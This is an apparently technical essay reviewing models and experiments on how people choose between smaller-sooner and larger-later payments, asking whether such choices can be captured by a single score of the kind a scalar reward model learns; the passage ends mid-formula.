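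The interval discounting model, which Scholten and Read proposed in the same paper, can produce both patterns. A person takes the larger-later option if

D(t₁, t₂) × v(x₂) > v(x₁), where D(t₁, t₂) = 1 / [1 + α(t₂^τ − t₁^τ)^θ]^(β/α)

The formula first raises each delay to the power τ, which lies between 0 and 1, so each extra month gets less weight the further away it is. It then takes the difference between the two weighted delays and converts it into a discount on the larger sum. A value of θ above 1 makes short intervals superadditive, while α makes longer ones subadditive. Fitted to the students' averages, the formula gave £673 for the three-week wait that began in week 1 and £1,030 for the 17-week wait. The fit is excellent, although the formula has four adjustable numbers and there were only nine averages to match.

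With τ = ½, θ = 1, α = 10 and β = 1.3, the model predicts that the person will choose the $100 in 19 months over the $118 in 22. Since τ = ½, the weighted delays are square roots. The square roots of 22 and 19 differ by 0.33, which gives a discount factor of 0.827. The $118 is therefore worth $97.57 in month 19, less than the $100 available then.

This hybrid model gives each sum its own value but compares the delays directly, so the value of an option depends on the other option. The larger sum's value today is D(0, t₁) × D(t₁, t₂) × v(x₂), which includes the smaller sum's delay, t₁. With the numbers above, $118 in 22 months is worth $59.56 today if the alternative comes in 19 months, but only $55.65 if the alternative comes in 16 months. A scalar reward model cannot give the same option two values. *Discounting by intervals* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2008) showed that the 2006 theory was inconsistent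 as stated and suggested a correction.

### Comparing the money as well

In *Beyond Discounting*, Read and Scholten (2006) asked why people would compare the two delays with each other but not the two sums. In response, they proposed the tradeoff model, in which people weigh the extra money against the extra wait. The version Scholten and Read published in 2010 has three parts.

The first part converts money and time into subjective amounts:

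v(x) = ln(1 + γx) / γ and w(t) = ln(1 + δt) / δ

Both curves flatten as they rise, so an extra dollar matters less on top of a large sum and an extra month matters less on top of a long delay. The numbers γ and δ set how quickly they flatten. The second part takes the differences:

X = v(x₂) − v(x₁) and T = w(t₂) − w(t₁)

The third part uses a tradeoff function for each attribute, Q_X for money and Q_T for time, to weight each difference. The person takes the larger-later option if the money difference counts for more than the time difference, or Q_X(X) > Q_T(T). In the simplest version, a difference counts at a low rate if it falls below some threshold and at a higher rate otherwise. If the low rate is zero, the person ignores differences below the threshold, as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder.

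With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the choice between $100 in 19 months and $118 in 22 months gives X = 8.6 and T = 0.98. If each unit of T counts for 7, the extra wait counts for 6.9. If X counts at its full rate of 1, the extra $18 counts for 8.6, so the person waits for the $118. If values of X below 10 count at only half that rate, the extra $18 counts for 4.3, so the person takes the $100.

Scholten and Read suggest that the thresholds depend on which attribute looks more similar across the two options. If the sums look alike and the delays don't, people underweight the money. This may make the model too flexible, because underweighting money favours the smaller-sooner option and underweighting time favours the larger-later one. The model predicts a choice only if something independent of the choice shows which difference will seem small.

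The model easily explains why people are more patient with larger sums. Someone who is indifferent between $100 in 1 month and $150 in 4 months will typically prefer $1,500 in 4 months to $1,000 in 1 month. With γ = 0.01, the difference in value is 22 for the smaller pair and 37 for the larger pair, while the wait stays the same. In a discounting model, the choice depends on the ratio between the two values, so multiplying both sums by ten changes nothing if value is proportional to money. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore had to give the value function v a special shape, in which value rises by a larger percentage from $100 to $110 than from $10 to $11.

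People's choices also depend on what they expect to receive. Someone due to receive $100 today might ask for an extra $10 to wait a month. If the same person were due to receive $110 in a month, they would usually give up less than $10 to have the money today. The first answer implies that $100 today and $110 in a month are equally good, but the second implies that the $110 is better. Scholten and Read explain this by loss aversion, the tendency for losing something to hurt more than gaining it pleases. People partly get used to what they expect, so giving it up feels like a loss. A score based only on the sum and the date cannot fit both answers, but one that also included what the person expected could.

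### When weighing differences gives a score

The three rules look more alike if we take logarithms of the two discounting formulas. In every case, the person takes the larger-later option if a money term is greater than a time term:

| Rule | Money term | Time term |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | ln v(x₂) − ln v(x₁) | (β/α) × [ln(1 + αt₂) − ln(1 + αt₁)] |
| Interval | ln v(x₂) − ln v(x₁) | (β/α) × ln[1 + α(t₂^τ − t₁^τ)^θ] |
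| Tradeoff | Q_X[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] | Q_T[w(t₂) − w(t₁)] |

So even the hyperbolic model, the standard alternative-based rule, describes a person who weighs a difference in money against a difference in time. As with the two flats, the choices alone don't reveal which method the person uses. Whether a score can represent the choices depends on whether the rule applies a nonlinear function to a difference after taking it. The hyperbolic model doesn't, so its terms separate into a value for each option. The interval model applies one to the difference in time, and the tradeoff model can apply one to each difference.

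Bending can produce a cycle. Three of the options in Scholten and Read's 2010 experiment were $510 in 1 week (A), $535.50 in 2 weeks (B), and $562.30 in 3 weeks (C). Suppose a person values every dollar equally and treats a one-week difference in delay as a $20 loss, but a two-week difference as a $60 loss, or $30 a week.

| Choice | Extra money | Cost of the extra wait | Option taken |
|---|---|---|---|
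| A or B | $25.50 | $20 | B |
| B or C | $26.80 | $20 | C |
| A or C | $52.30 | $60 | A |

The person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No score can fit these choices.

Now suppose the person counts each week of waiting as a $20 loss, however many weeks separate the options. Waiting from week 1 to week 3 counts as a $40 loss, which is less than the extra $52.30 from C, so the person chooses C over A and the cycle disappears. The person's choices follow the score x − 20t, which is 490 for A, 495.50 for B and 502.30 for C. The person may still choose by comparing the extra money with the extra wait, but a reward model with one number per option could predict every choice.

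The same thing happens with curved value and time functions, provided that each tradeoff function is a straight line. If Q_X(X) = λX and Q_T(T) = κT, the tradeoff model gives each option the score λv(x) − κw(t). Tversky's theorem for two attributes also allows curved tradeoff functions, if they have the same shape and don't change from one choice to the next. The second condition rules out thresholds that shift with the options on offer.

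*Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* (Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2018) includes scores of this subtractive form among the models that guarantee transitive preferences. Some researchers had already proposed such scores as discounting models.

### Waiting six months but not three

The first of Scholten and Read's three experiments in 2010 was an online survey of 196 people. Each person made eight choices, two for each of four starting sums. For $100, the choices were:

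- $100 in 19 months (A) or $118 in 22 months (B)
- $100 in 16 months (C) or $136 in 22 months (D)

The second choice doubles both the extra wait and the extra money. In the first choice, 60% took the smaller-sooner option, but in the second, 62% took the larger-later one. About a third of the participants switched between the two choices, and 82% of those who switched went from the smaller sum to the larger. The other starting sums produced the same shift:

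| Smaller sum | Took it when the wait was 3 months longer for 18% more | Took it when the wait was 6 months longer for 36% more |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 29% | 13% |
| $100 | 60% | 38% |
| $50 | 62% | 44% |
| $25 | 68% | 47% |

Hyperbolic discounting rules out this shift if extra dollars never become more valuable as the sum grows. A person who prefers $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 should also prefer $100 in 16 months to $118 in 19, because the three-month interval counts for at least as much when it comes sooner. The same person should prefer $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22, because the second $18 is worth no more than the first. These two preferences imply that the person should prefer $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22, but most participants chose the $136. Scholten and Read call this strong subadditivity, because the effect is strong enough to outweigh both tendencies that work against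 it. They prove that Samuelson's constant rate cannot explain the shift either.

The numbers used earlier to illustrate the three rules give these results:

| Rule | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | $11.89 against $11.52, so A | $14.79 against $13.28, so C |
| Interval | $100 against $97.57, so A | $100 against $103.95, so D |
| Tradeoff | wait 6.9, money 4.3, so A | wait 14.5, money 16.6, so D |

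Under the tradeoff model, the person switches because the extra $36 passes the threshold and counts in full, while the extra $18 counts at half the rate.

These choices are still compatible with a score. We can assume that people prefer C to A, because C is the same $100 three months sooner, and D to B, because D is more money on the same date. Together with the majority choices, that gives a consistent ordering:

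$136 in 22 months > $100 in 16 months > $100 in 19 months > $118 in 22 months

Even a simple score gives this order. Each dollar adds one point, waiting from month 16 to month 19 subtracts 10 points, and waiting from month 19 to month 22 subtracts another 20. The four options, in the order above, score 106, 100, 90 and 88. This score is unusual because it subtracts more for the later three months than for the earlier three, which is the reverse of hyperbolic discounting. Training a neural network on these choices would not rule it out.

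No answers to these two questions could have ruled out a score. Each person could answer in four ways, and all four fit an ordering in which more money is better and sooner is better. The argument against discounting relies on a fifth option, $118 in 19 months, which the survey never offered. If people had preferred $100 in 16 months to $118 in 19, and $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22, while still preferring $136 in 22 months to $100 in 16, their preferences would have formed a cycle.

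### Waiting one year but not two

The second experiment used much larger sums and tested for the opposite effect. Each of 233 people made three choices between a smaller sum in 12 months and $10,250 later.

| Smaller-sooner | Larger-later | Share taking the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| $8,250 in 12 months | $10,250 in 24 months | 60% |
| $6,250 in 12 months | $10,250 in 36 months | 48% |
| $4,250 in 12 months | $10,250 in 48 months | 48% |

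Each additional year brought another $2,000. Most people would wait one year for $2,000, but slightly fewer than half would wait two years for $4,000 or three years for $6,000. The two narrow majorities against waiting could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47 and p = 0.56), but the shift away from waiting was clear. Between the first choice and the second, 59 people switched to the smaller sum and 30 switched to the larger. Between the first choice and the third, 41 switched to the smaller sum and 13 to the larger.

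Under hyperbolic discounting, someone who prefers $10,250 in 24 months to $8,250 in 12 should also prefer $10,250 in 36 months to $8,250 in 24, because the year between the payments is further off. They should also prefer $8,250 in 24 months to $6,250 in 12, because going from $8,250 to $6,250 loses at least as much value as going from $10,250 to $8,250. Together, these preferences imply that they should prefer $10,250 in 36 months to $6,250 in 12. The people who switched to the smaller sum chose the $6,250 instead, a pattern Scholten and Read call strong superadditivity.

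The interval model can reproduce the majorities if α approaches zero, τ = 1, θ = 1.5 and β = 0.2, with time measured in years. The $10,250 is then worth $8,392 a year earlier, which is more than the $8,250 on offer. It is worth $5,822 two years earlier and $3,626 three years earlier, which are less than the $6,250 and $4,250 on offer. Under the tradeoff model, people instead underweight the first year of extra waiting because 12 and 24 months seem similar when thousands of dollars are at stake.

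A score fits these majorities as well. Again give each dollar one point, and subtract 1,500 points for the first extra year, 3,000 for the second and 3,000 for the third. From most to least preferred, the options are:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| $10,250 in 24 months | 8,750 |
| $8,250 in 12 months | 8,250 |
| $6,250 in 12 months | 6,250 |
| $10,250 in 36 months | 5,750 |
| $4,250 in 12 months | 4,250 |
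| $10,250 in 48 months | 2,750 |

Both experiments are therefore evidence against the usual discounting formulas, and Scholten and Read's explanation, that people compare attributes, is plausible. But neither result is a reason to think a scalar reward model would fail, because a reward model doesn't have to follow a discounting formula and can learn any score the training data support.

### Looking for cycles with small and large sums

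A cycle can appear only if the same options recur in different pairs. In *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, Roelofsma and Read (2000) paired four such options: 7 guilders in 1 week, 8 in 2 weeks, 9 in 4 weeks and 10 in 7 weeks. In the most common cycle, people took the smaller, sooner sum in every neighbouring pair but chose 10 guilders in 7 weeks over 7 guilders in 1 week. This cycle is subadditive because people discounted less over the whole six-week wait than over its three parts combined.

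In 2006 Scholten and Read asked 120 students to choose between pairs of large sums: £500 in 1 week, £525 in 2, £550 in 3 and £575 in 4. The answers of 84 students were transitive, mostly because they always waited or never did. Of the other 36 sets of answers, the published tables classify only 30. Twelve of these had superadditive cycles, in which the student waited for the larger sum in neighbouring pairs but took the smaller one when the options were further apart. Five had subadditive cycles, and 13 fitted neither category. If all the cyclic patterns had been equally likely, about seven of the 30 would have been superadditive, five subadditive and 18 neither. Scholten and Read call the difference significant, although the p-value was 0.06.

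Small sums had produced mainly subadditive cycles and large sums mainly superadditive ones, but the two studies used different people, currencies and delays. The third experiment of 2010 brought both conditions together. Each of 205 people chose from all six pairs of four large sums and all six pairs of four small ones:

| Delay | Large sum | Small sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $510.00 | $26.40 |
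| 2 weeks | $535.50 | $27.70 |
| 3 weeks | $562.30 | $29.10 |
| 4 weeks | $590.40 | $30.60 |

The small sums are the large ones divided by 19.3 and rounded. Scholten and Read expected a week to seem short when it brought an extra $25 and long when it brought an extra $1.30. If so, large sums should produce more superadditive cycles and small sums more subadditive ones. They use the term inseparability to mean that the weight people give to time depends on the money involved.

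The numbers of people with each kind of cycle were:

| | Superadditive | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|
| Large sums | 44 | 17 |
| Small sums | 25 | 29 |

Six people showed both kinds of cycle with large sums, and four did with small sums. Scholten and Read found that superadditive cycles were more common with large sums than with small ones (p = 0.01), and that with large sums they were more common than subadditive cycles (p < 0.001). Two other differences were not significant at the 5% level. Subadditive cycles were more common with small sums than with large ones (p = 0.06). With small sums, the difference between 29 subadditive and 25 superadditive cycles could easily be chance (p = 0.56).

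About three quarters of the 205 people gave transitive answers, with no cycle: 150 did with large sums and 155 with small sums. Six questions with two options each can be answered in 64 ways, 24 of which are transitive, so random answers would have produced only about 77 transitive sets in each case.

### How many of these cycles could be mistakes?

The participants answered each question only once, so some of the cycles probably came from mistakes. Mistakes could even explain why the kind of cycle depended on the size of the sums.

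Suppose someone always prefers to wait but makes a mistake on one of the six questions. If the mistake is on a neighbouring pair, such as weeks 1 and 2, those two options swap places in the ordering and no cycle appears. If it is on one of the three more distant pairs, it creates a superadditive cycle, because the person chose to wait over each shorter interval but not over the whole one. For someone who never prefers to wait, the same kind of mistake creates a subadditive cycle. Larger sums make more people willing to wait, so mistakes alone would produce more superadditive cycles with large sums and more subadditive ones with small sums.

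For example, suppose that 85% of people always prefer to wait when the sums are large and 40% when they are small, that everyone else never prefers to wait, and that each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake. Nobody in this example has cyclic preferences. The expected numbers are close to the actual ones:

| | Found in the experiment | Expected from mistakes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Large sums: transitive | 150 | 153 |
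| Large sums: superadditive | 44 | 42 |
| Large sums: subadditive | 17 | 13 |
| Small sums: transitive | 155 | 153 |
| Small sums: superadditive | 25 | 24 |
| Small sums: subadditive | 29 | 32 |

The example also implies that people will take the smaller-sooner option 36 percentage points more often when the sums are small, and the difference in the experiment was 38 points. The three percentages in the example are guesses that suit the data, so the match doesn't prove that every cycle was a mistake. But the experiment can't distinguish cyclic preferences from ordinary ones reported with a few errors, so it doesn't rule out a single score.

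Inseparability was also supposed to rule out the interval model. Under that model with fixed parameters, a person's discounting over a given set of weeks may be subadditive or superadditive, but it cannot switch from one to the other when the sums change. Refuting the model for an individual would require that person to show a superadditive cycle with large sums and a subadditive cycle with small sums over the same weeks. The published tables don't show how many people did this. If people differ in how they discount, changing the sums could also change which people show a cycle, without anyone switching from one kind to the other.

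### Asking the same people again

Later researchers asked each person to make the same choices many times. Junyi Dai, a psychologist, analysed such repeated choices and rarely found intransitive preferences, even by the stricter standards for choice percentages. Regenwetter and Cavagnaro's group compared 20 probabilistic models for each of 61 people on six sets of options, and also found no systematic violations of transitivity in its two experiments. Those analyses dealt with models of transitive preferences, and the group left rules that allow cycles to a separate paper with other participants and options.

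*Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* (Scholten, 2017), a reply to Dai, acknowledged that earlier applications of the tradeoff model to cycles had relied on people making each choice once, often with answers pooled across participants. But Scholten argued that a shortage of cycles is not evidence against the model. He is right that the model doesn't require cycles, since someone who counts every week of delay as $20 follows it and never produces one.

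## Which rule predicts choices over time best

Someone can follow the tradeoff model without ever producing a cycle, so searching for cycles can't settle how people choose. Another approach is to fit each rule to a large set of ordinary choices and see which one predicts them best. An attribute-based rule can predict best even if everyone's preferences are transitive. That result would be evidence about how people choose, but it would be evidence against a single score only if the rule's formula applies a nonlinear function to the differences between options.

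### How a Bayesian contest penalises flexibility

In 2014 the inventors of the tradeoff model compared it with the hyperbolic and interval models, using very general versions of all three. A general version has more adjustable numbers, so a rule is less likely to lose just because it was given the wrong curve. But a flexible formula can also fit errors and chance patterns in the data, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility.

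Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, explain Bayesian model comparison using the stock market. Each model is like a portfolio that starts with the same amount of money, divided among the possible values of the model's parameters. Values that predict the data well earn a good return, and the return on the whole portfolio measures the evidence for the model. Because every portfolio starts with the same amount, a model that allows for many possibilities has less money on each one.

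Suppose someone faces the same choice ten times and waits for the larger sum eight times. Rule A allows any chance of waiting from 50% to 100%, and rule B allows any chance from 0% to 100%. Both rules fit best at 80%, and equally well. But B puts half its prior probability on chances below 50%, where eight waits out of ten are unlikely, so the evidence favours A by about 1.9 to 1. If the person had waited only twice, the evidence would have favoured B by about 15 to 1.

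In the 2014 comparison, the tradeoff model predicted choices better than the interval model, which in turn did better than the hyperbolic model. The researchers concluded that people compare sums and delays directly instead of discounting future money.

This result doesn't rule out a single score, because some versions of the tradeoff model are scores themselves. The model also subtracts a penalty for waiting from the value of the money, whereas discounting multiplies that value by a fraction. That difference alone could explain a better fit, and a single score can also be calculated by subtraction.

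### Several payments instead of one

In 2016 the same researchers extended the comparison to sequences of payments. One question offered people either $1,000 in two years or two payments of $500, one in a year and one in three years. At any interest rate other than zero, the two payments are worth more today. At 10%, for example, they are worth $830, compared with $826 for the single payment. Yet 71% of 429 Americans and 79% of 321 British people chose the single payment. Colleagues and students who made the same choice explained that they would receive the full amount sooner.

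Scholten and colleagues built this idea into the tradeoff model by giving each sequence a duration. The duration is an average of the payment dates, each weighted by the total value received by then. If value is proportional to money, the two payments of $500 have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, because $500 has arrived after one year and $1,000 after three. Their duration is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3, or 2.33 years. The single payment has a shorter duration of 2 years, which counts in its favour.

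The formula predicts that listing payments of £0 can change which plan people prefer. For example, one plan might pay £800 in two years, and another £400 in one year and £400 in three. Written out in full, the first plan pays £0, £800 and £0, and the second pays £400, £0 and £400. The zeros add dates to the averages, which raises the first plan's duration from 2 to 2.5 years and lowers the second's from 2.33 to 2.25, so the second plan now has the shorter duration. In an experiment with 703 British residents, most people preferred the single payment when the zeros were hidden and the two payments when they were shown. Ordinary discounting can't explain this, because £0 is worth nothing on any date.

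Three further experiments, one with real money at stake, compared the models person by person. The tradeoff model described most participants' choices best.

The winning model is a score. A sequence's duration depends only on its own payments, so the model gives each sequence the number

score = total value of the payments − κ × weighted duration

where κ is the price of waiting. Scholten and colleagues point out that their formula can be rearranged in this way but still insist that the model is attribute-based. They argue that a sequence of positive payments might get a negative score, which they find formally unacceptable and psychologically implausible.

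That objection matters if the score is read as what a sequence is worth, but it doesn't apply to a scalar reward model, whose scores have no natural zero. Such a model can also account for the effect of the zeros, because "£800 in two years" and a plan that spells out two payments of £0 are different texts and can get different scores. It would fail to represent the choices only if the value of one plan depended on how the other was described.

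### Testing rules on new choices

Another way to penalise flexibility is to fit each model to some of the choices and test it on the rest. A model that has fitted chance patterns in the first set will predict the second set badly. *Money Earlier or Later?* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) used this method to compare three attribute-based models with exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The exponential model uses Samuelson's constant discount rate, and the quasi-hyperbolic model adds a one-off penalty for any reward that isn't immediate.

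Their own model, called ITCH (short for intertemporal choice heuristic), uses simple arithmetic. People notice how many dollars separate the two sums and what percentage separates them, and do the same with the delays. With x₁ and t₁ for the earlier option and x₂ and t₂ for the later one, the log-odds of waiting are

b₀ + b₁(x₂ − x₁) + b₂(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ + b₃(t₂ − t₁) + b₄(t₂ − t₁)/t̄

where x̄ is the average of the two sums, t̄ is the average of the two delays, and each b is a weight.

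Ericson and colleagues illustrate the model with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, measuring time in days. With these weights, it predicts that 68% of choices between $10 today and $20 tomorrow will be for the $20. If both payments come ten days later, the figure rises to 72%, because one day is a much smaller share of the wait. If the sums are ten times larger and the dates stay the same, it rises above 99%. So without a discount function, the formula reproduces the familiar findings that people are more patient when both dates are further away and when the sums are larger.

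The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them 25 hypothetical choices. The sums ranged from one cent to $100,000 and the delays from zero to six weeks. Each participant saw the choices in one of five formats, such as "$5 today or $10 in 4 weeks" or "$5 today or $5 plus an additional $5 in 4 weeks". They fitted each model to a random 75% of the choices, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times.

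The error is the average gap between the predicted probability of waiting and the actual choice, which counts as 1 if the person waited and 0 if not. Guessing by coin flip gives an error of 0.5. The baseline in the table below predicts the overall rate of waiting every time, regardless of the sums and delays.

| Model | Error, all formats together | Error, standard format |
|---|---|---|
| ITCH | 0.400 | 0.316 |
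| DRIFT (attribute-based) | 0.408 | 0.324 |
| Tradeoff | 0.458 | 0.405 |
| Baseline | 0.467 | 0.412 |
| Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic | 0.492 | 0.469 to 0.471 |

The three discounting models did worse than a baseline that used no information about the options. But this has more to do with how the researchers turned values into probabilities than with discounting. In the versions they tested, the log-odds of waiting are proportional to the difference between the discounted values. Suppose waiting four weeks takes 20% off the value of money. Then $10 in four weeks is worth $8, or $3 more than $5 today. If people take the $10 three times as often as the $5, the formula implies that they are almost certain to take $10,000 in four weeks over $5,000 today, because the difference is now $3,000. No single constant of proportionality could work for sums that ranged from one cent to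 $100,000.

Ericson and colleagues also tested versions of the discounting models in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two discounted values, so they are the same for $10 against $5 as for $10,000 against $5,000. Across all formats, the errors fell to 0.417 for exponential discounting, 0.413 for hyperbolic and 0.411 for quasi-hyperbolic. ITCH's lead over the best discounting model shrank from 0.092 to 0.011, and all three discounting models had lower errors than the tradeoff model in every format.

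One version uses the discounted value as the score, and the other uses its logarithm. For any given discount rate, both rank every pair of options the same way, so most of the apparent failure of discounting came from the spacing of the scores rather than their order. A neural network trained on the same choices could learn the spacing itself.

The tradeoff model's poor result is suspicious for a related reason. The version tested here has curved functions for money and time but counts each difference in proportion to its size, so it too gives each option a single score. If its money curve is steep enough at the start, that curve is almost exactly logarithmic, and if its time curve is also nearly straight, the model is almost identical to exponential discounting with ratio-based odds. It therefore shouldn't fit much worse than that model, but its error was 0.458, compared with 0.417. Most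 likely, the fitting procedure didn't find the tradeoff model's best parameters.

### Is the winner a score?

Only part of ITCH can be represented as a score for each option. The differences in dollars and days come from subtracting one option's number from the other's, but the relative differences can't be written that way because they don't add up. Going from $5 to $10 is a relative difference of 0.67, since the $5 gap is two thirds of the $7.50 average. Going from $10 to $20 is also 0.67, but going from $5 to $20 is only 1.2, less than the two steps combined.

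This can produce a cycle. Suppose someone gives the relative difference in money a weight of 1, counts each week of waiting as a loss of 0.21, and ignores everything else in the formula:

| Choice | Relative difference in money | Cost of the extra wait | Option taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 today or $10 in 3 weeks | 0.67 | 0.63 | $10 |
| $10 in 3 weeks or $20 in 6 weeks | 0.67 | 0.63 | $20 |
| $5 today or $20 in 6 weeks | 1.20 | 1.26 | $5 |

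The relative difference in time has a similar effect in the opposite direction. It equals 2 whenever one payment is immediate, however long the wait for the other, so it is the same whether the later payment comes in week 3 or week 6.

The constant b₀ also doesn't fit a single score, because it raises or lowers the chance of choosing whichever option comes later. If it favours earlier payments, it penalises $10 in 3 weeks when the alternative is $5 today, but not when the alternative is $20 in 6 weeks. We could treat the constant as a response habit, like a tendency to pick the option on the left of the screen, and keep a score for everything else, but we would still have to drop the percentage differences from the rule.

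The DRIFT model also doesn't give each option its own score, because one of its terms, the interest rate a person would earn by waiting, depends on both options.

The two best models were not scores, but they beat only a few simple score formulas, and by small margins once the odds depended on ratios. The comparison did not include a flexible score that could learn any curve for money and time. The computer also generated the questions at random, so the experiment wasn't designed to show participants the same options in different pairs, which a test for cycles would require.

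### One person at a time

Ericson and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all participants, which can hide what individuals do. If half the participants always wait and the other half never do, the best prediction for the group is a 50% chance of waiting, and the error is 0.5. Someone who knew which half each person belonged to would make no errors.

In *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, Wulff and van den Bos (2018) reanalysed the same data and fitted each participant separately. Every model predicted much better. ITCH's error fell from 0.40 to 0.22. The error of the discounting models, which now used ratio-based odds, fell from about 0.41 to between 0.25 and 0.29.

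They also objected to the measure of error. Suppose someone waits 70% of the time in one kind of choice. A model that gives the correct probability, 70%, has an average error of 0.42, while a model that predicts 100% has an average error of only 0.30 because it is exactly right seven times out of ten. The measure therefore favors exaggerated probabilities and can't identify the model with the most accurate ones.

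Wulff and van den Bos preferred log-loss, which averages −log of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Developers use the same loss to train reward models. In the example, predicting the true rate of 70% gives an average loss of 0.61, and predicting 99% gives 1.39. Log-loss was also the natural choice because both teams had fitted the models by maximising likelihood, which is the same as minimising log-loss.

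The ranking reversed. A coin flip has a log-loss of 0.69, and a baseline that ignored the sums and delays scored 0.58. The discounting models with ratio-based odds scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The tradeoff model scored above 0.60 in both versions tested, and ITCH and DRIFT scored above 1.0, much worse than a coin flip.

Overfitting probably explains much of this. Each person supplied about 19 training choices (three quarters of 25), and ITCH has five weights, which can often separate that many choices perfectly. The fitted weights can then grow without limit, pushing the predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. Log-loss heavily penalizes such extreme predictions when they are wrong on new choices. The baseline's good performance suggests that 25 choices per person were barely enough to fit any of the formulas.

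The best result belonged to exponential discounting, the oldest and simplest of the discounting models. Wulff and van den Bos suspected that the short delays explained its surprising success, since six weeks leaves little room for a discount rate to change. With ratio-based odds, its formula for the log-odds of waiting is

a × [ln x₂ − ln x₁] − b × [t₂ − t₁]

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the person. Like the hyperbolic formula earlier, this can describe someone who values each option separately or someone who compares attributes. The winning model is a score, a × ln x − b × t, and its success says nothing about which reading describes the person's thinking.

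Wulff and van den Bos did not claim to have settled the question in favor of discounting. An attribute-based model fitted a substantial minority of participants best, and different technical assumptions might change the results again. They concluded that choices alone may not support strong claims about people's mental processes.

### A discount rate that changes from one choice to the next

All the models so far give each person fixed preferences and put the randomness in the step from values to choices. *Variable time preference*, by He, Golman and Bhatia, lets the preferences vary too. Its model uses ordinary exponential discounting, in which each month of delay multiplies the value of money by a number δ between 0 and 1. But the model draws δ at random for each choice, so the same person is sometimes patient and sometimes not.

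In one example, someone chooses between $5 now and $10 in a month, and then between $5 in a month and $10 in two months. With a fixed discount factor δ, the better option must be the same in both choices, but people often switch from the $5 to the $10 in the second choice.

Suppose instead that δ is 0.2 on half of the occasions and 0.7 on the other half, and that the log-odds of waiting equal the difference in discounted value:

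| δ | $10 rather than $5, first choice | $10 rather than $5, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 80% |
| Average | 46% | 58% |

The person chooses the $5 more than half the time when it is immediate, but chooses the $10 more than half the time when both payments are delayed by another month. On impatient occasions, this delay makes both payments worth so little that the person hardly cares which one they get and chooses almost at random. The delay makes much less difference on patient occasions. If δ were always 0.45, the average of its two values, the person would choose the $10 in 38% of cases without the added delay and 44% with it, so the $5 would remain the majority choice.

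Lisheng He and colleagues found in two experiments that exponential discounting fit choices better when the discount factor δ could vary, and that this variable model described individuals' choice probabilities better than hyperbolic models did. So a pattern that psychologists had attributed to the shape of the discount function may come from averaging over a person's changing moods.

The variable model gives each option a score on each occasion, but no single score holds across occasions. The third experiment by He and colleagues tested a case like the earlier one of the corrected spelling mistake. Suppose δ is 0.5 on half of the occasions and 0.95 on the other half. A person offered $9 in a month or $15 in six months takes the $9 when impatient and the $15 when patient. Raising the $9 to $10 changes neither choice, so the split stays 50–50. But the person always prefers $10 in a month to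 $9 in a month, so strong stochastic transitivity would require them to choose the $10 over the $15 every time. The researchers found violations of this kind when one option was better than another in every respect.

No fixed score with a single curve can fit those percentages. But if only δ varies, an ordinary exponential score that uses the median δ can still match the majority choice in every pair of single payments. A person takes the later, larger sum whenever δ is above a threshold that depends on the pair, so more than half of the choices go to that sum exactly when the median δ is above the threshold. A reward model trained on such choices could therefore rank the options correctly but mispredict how often people choose one over another.

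### Watching people decide

Different mental processes can lead to the same choice, so some researchers record where people look, or which boxes they open on a screen that hides the sums and delays. People who value each option separately should tend to go from a sum to its delay, while those who compare attributes should tend to go from one sum to the other and from one delay to the other.

Reeck et al. (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, call models of the first kind integrative. As the title indicates, they treated the way people search for information as both a sign and a cause of their patience. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* cites this work, along with an eye-tracking study by Amasino and colleagues, as evidence that people often compare options one attribute at a time.

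The format of a question may affect which rule a person uses. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, which combined eye-tracking with brain scans, describes one hypothesis about why people respond differently to dates and delays. A person can combine "$118" and "22 months" directly into a value. A calendar date first has to be converted into a delay, so it may be easier to compare the two dates with each other. If so, the same person could use different rules when the same options are displayed differently. A scalar reward model takes only the text of an answer as input, so it can't account for a screen layout that encourages raters to compare answers point by point.

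This evidence is better suited than choice data to showing that people compare attributes. But looking from one sum to another doesn't show how much the difference affects the choice, and most integrative models don't explicitly predict the order in which people gather information. Someone could read both sums first, then both delays, and still work out a value for each option.

*Comparing Incommensurable Quantities* argues that people are unlikely to make choices over time by discounting and adding at all, citing eye-tracking studies and experiments that increased mental load or primed a strategy. One alternative it describes is the equate-to-differentiate model, in which people ignore the smaller difference between two options and choose based on the larger one.

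With only two attributes, this rule and a weighted sum both pick the option with the larger advantage. The choices therefore fit a score as long as the subjective scales for money and time stay fixed, even though the person ignored one attribute completely in every choice.

The two rules make different predictions when options have three attributes. In the earlier example, three answers that differed in accuracy, clarity and warmth formed a cycle when a rater squared the differences. They form the same cycle if the rater goes by the largest difference alone: A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on warmth. Experiments that vary only money and time can't show whether this shortcut would cause problems for written answers.

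### What response times add

How long people take to choose is another source of evidence. The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts midway between two boundaries, one for each option. The person chooses the option whose boundary the total reaches first. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the total's movement. Choices are quicker and more consistent when the drift rate is further from zero.

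*Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, a large study that fitted this model to choices with exact and ambiguous delays, notes that in earlier research simple attribute-based versions often fit better than hyperbolic ones. It cites five diffusion studies that found this, and several others that used only choices. Its own analysis compared several variants of both kinds.

In the hyperbolic version, the drift rate is proportional to the difference between the two discounted values. In a simple attribute-based version, it is a weighted difference in money minus a weighted difference in delay. If v is the drift rate, b is the distance from the starting point to each boundary, and the noise has a variance of 1, then

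P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

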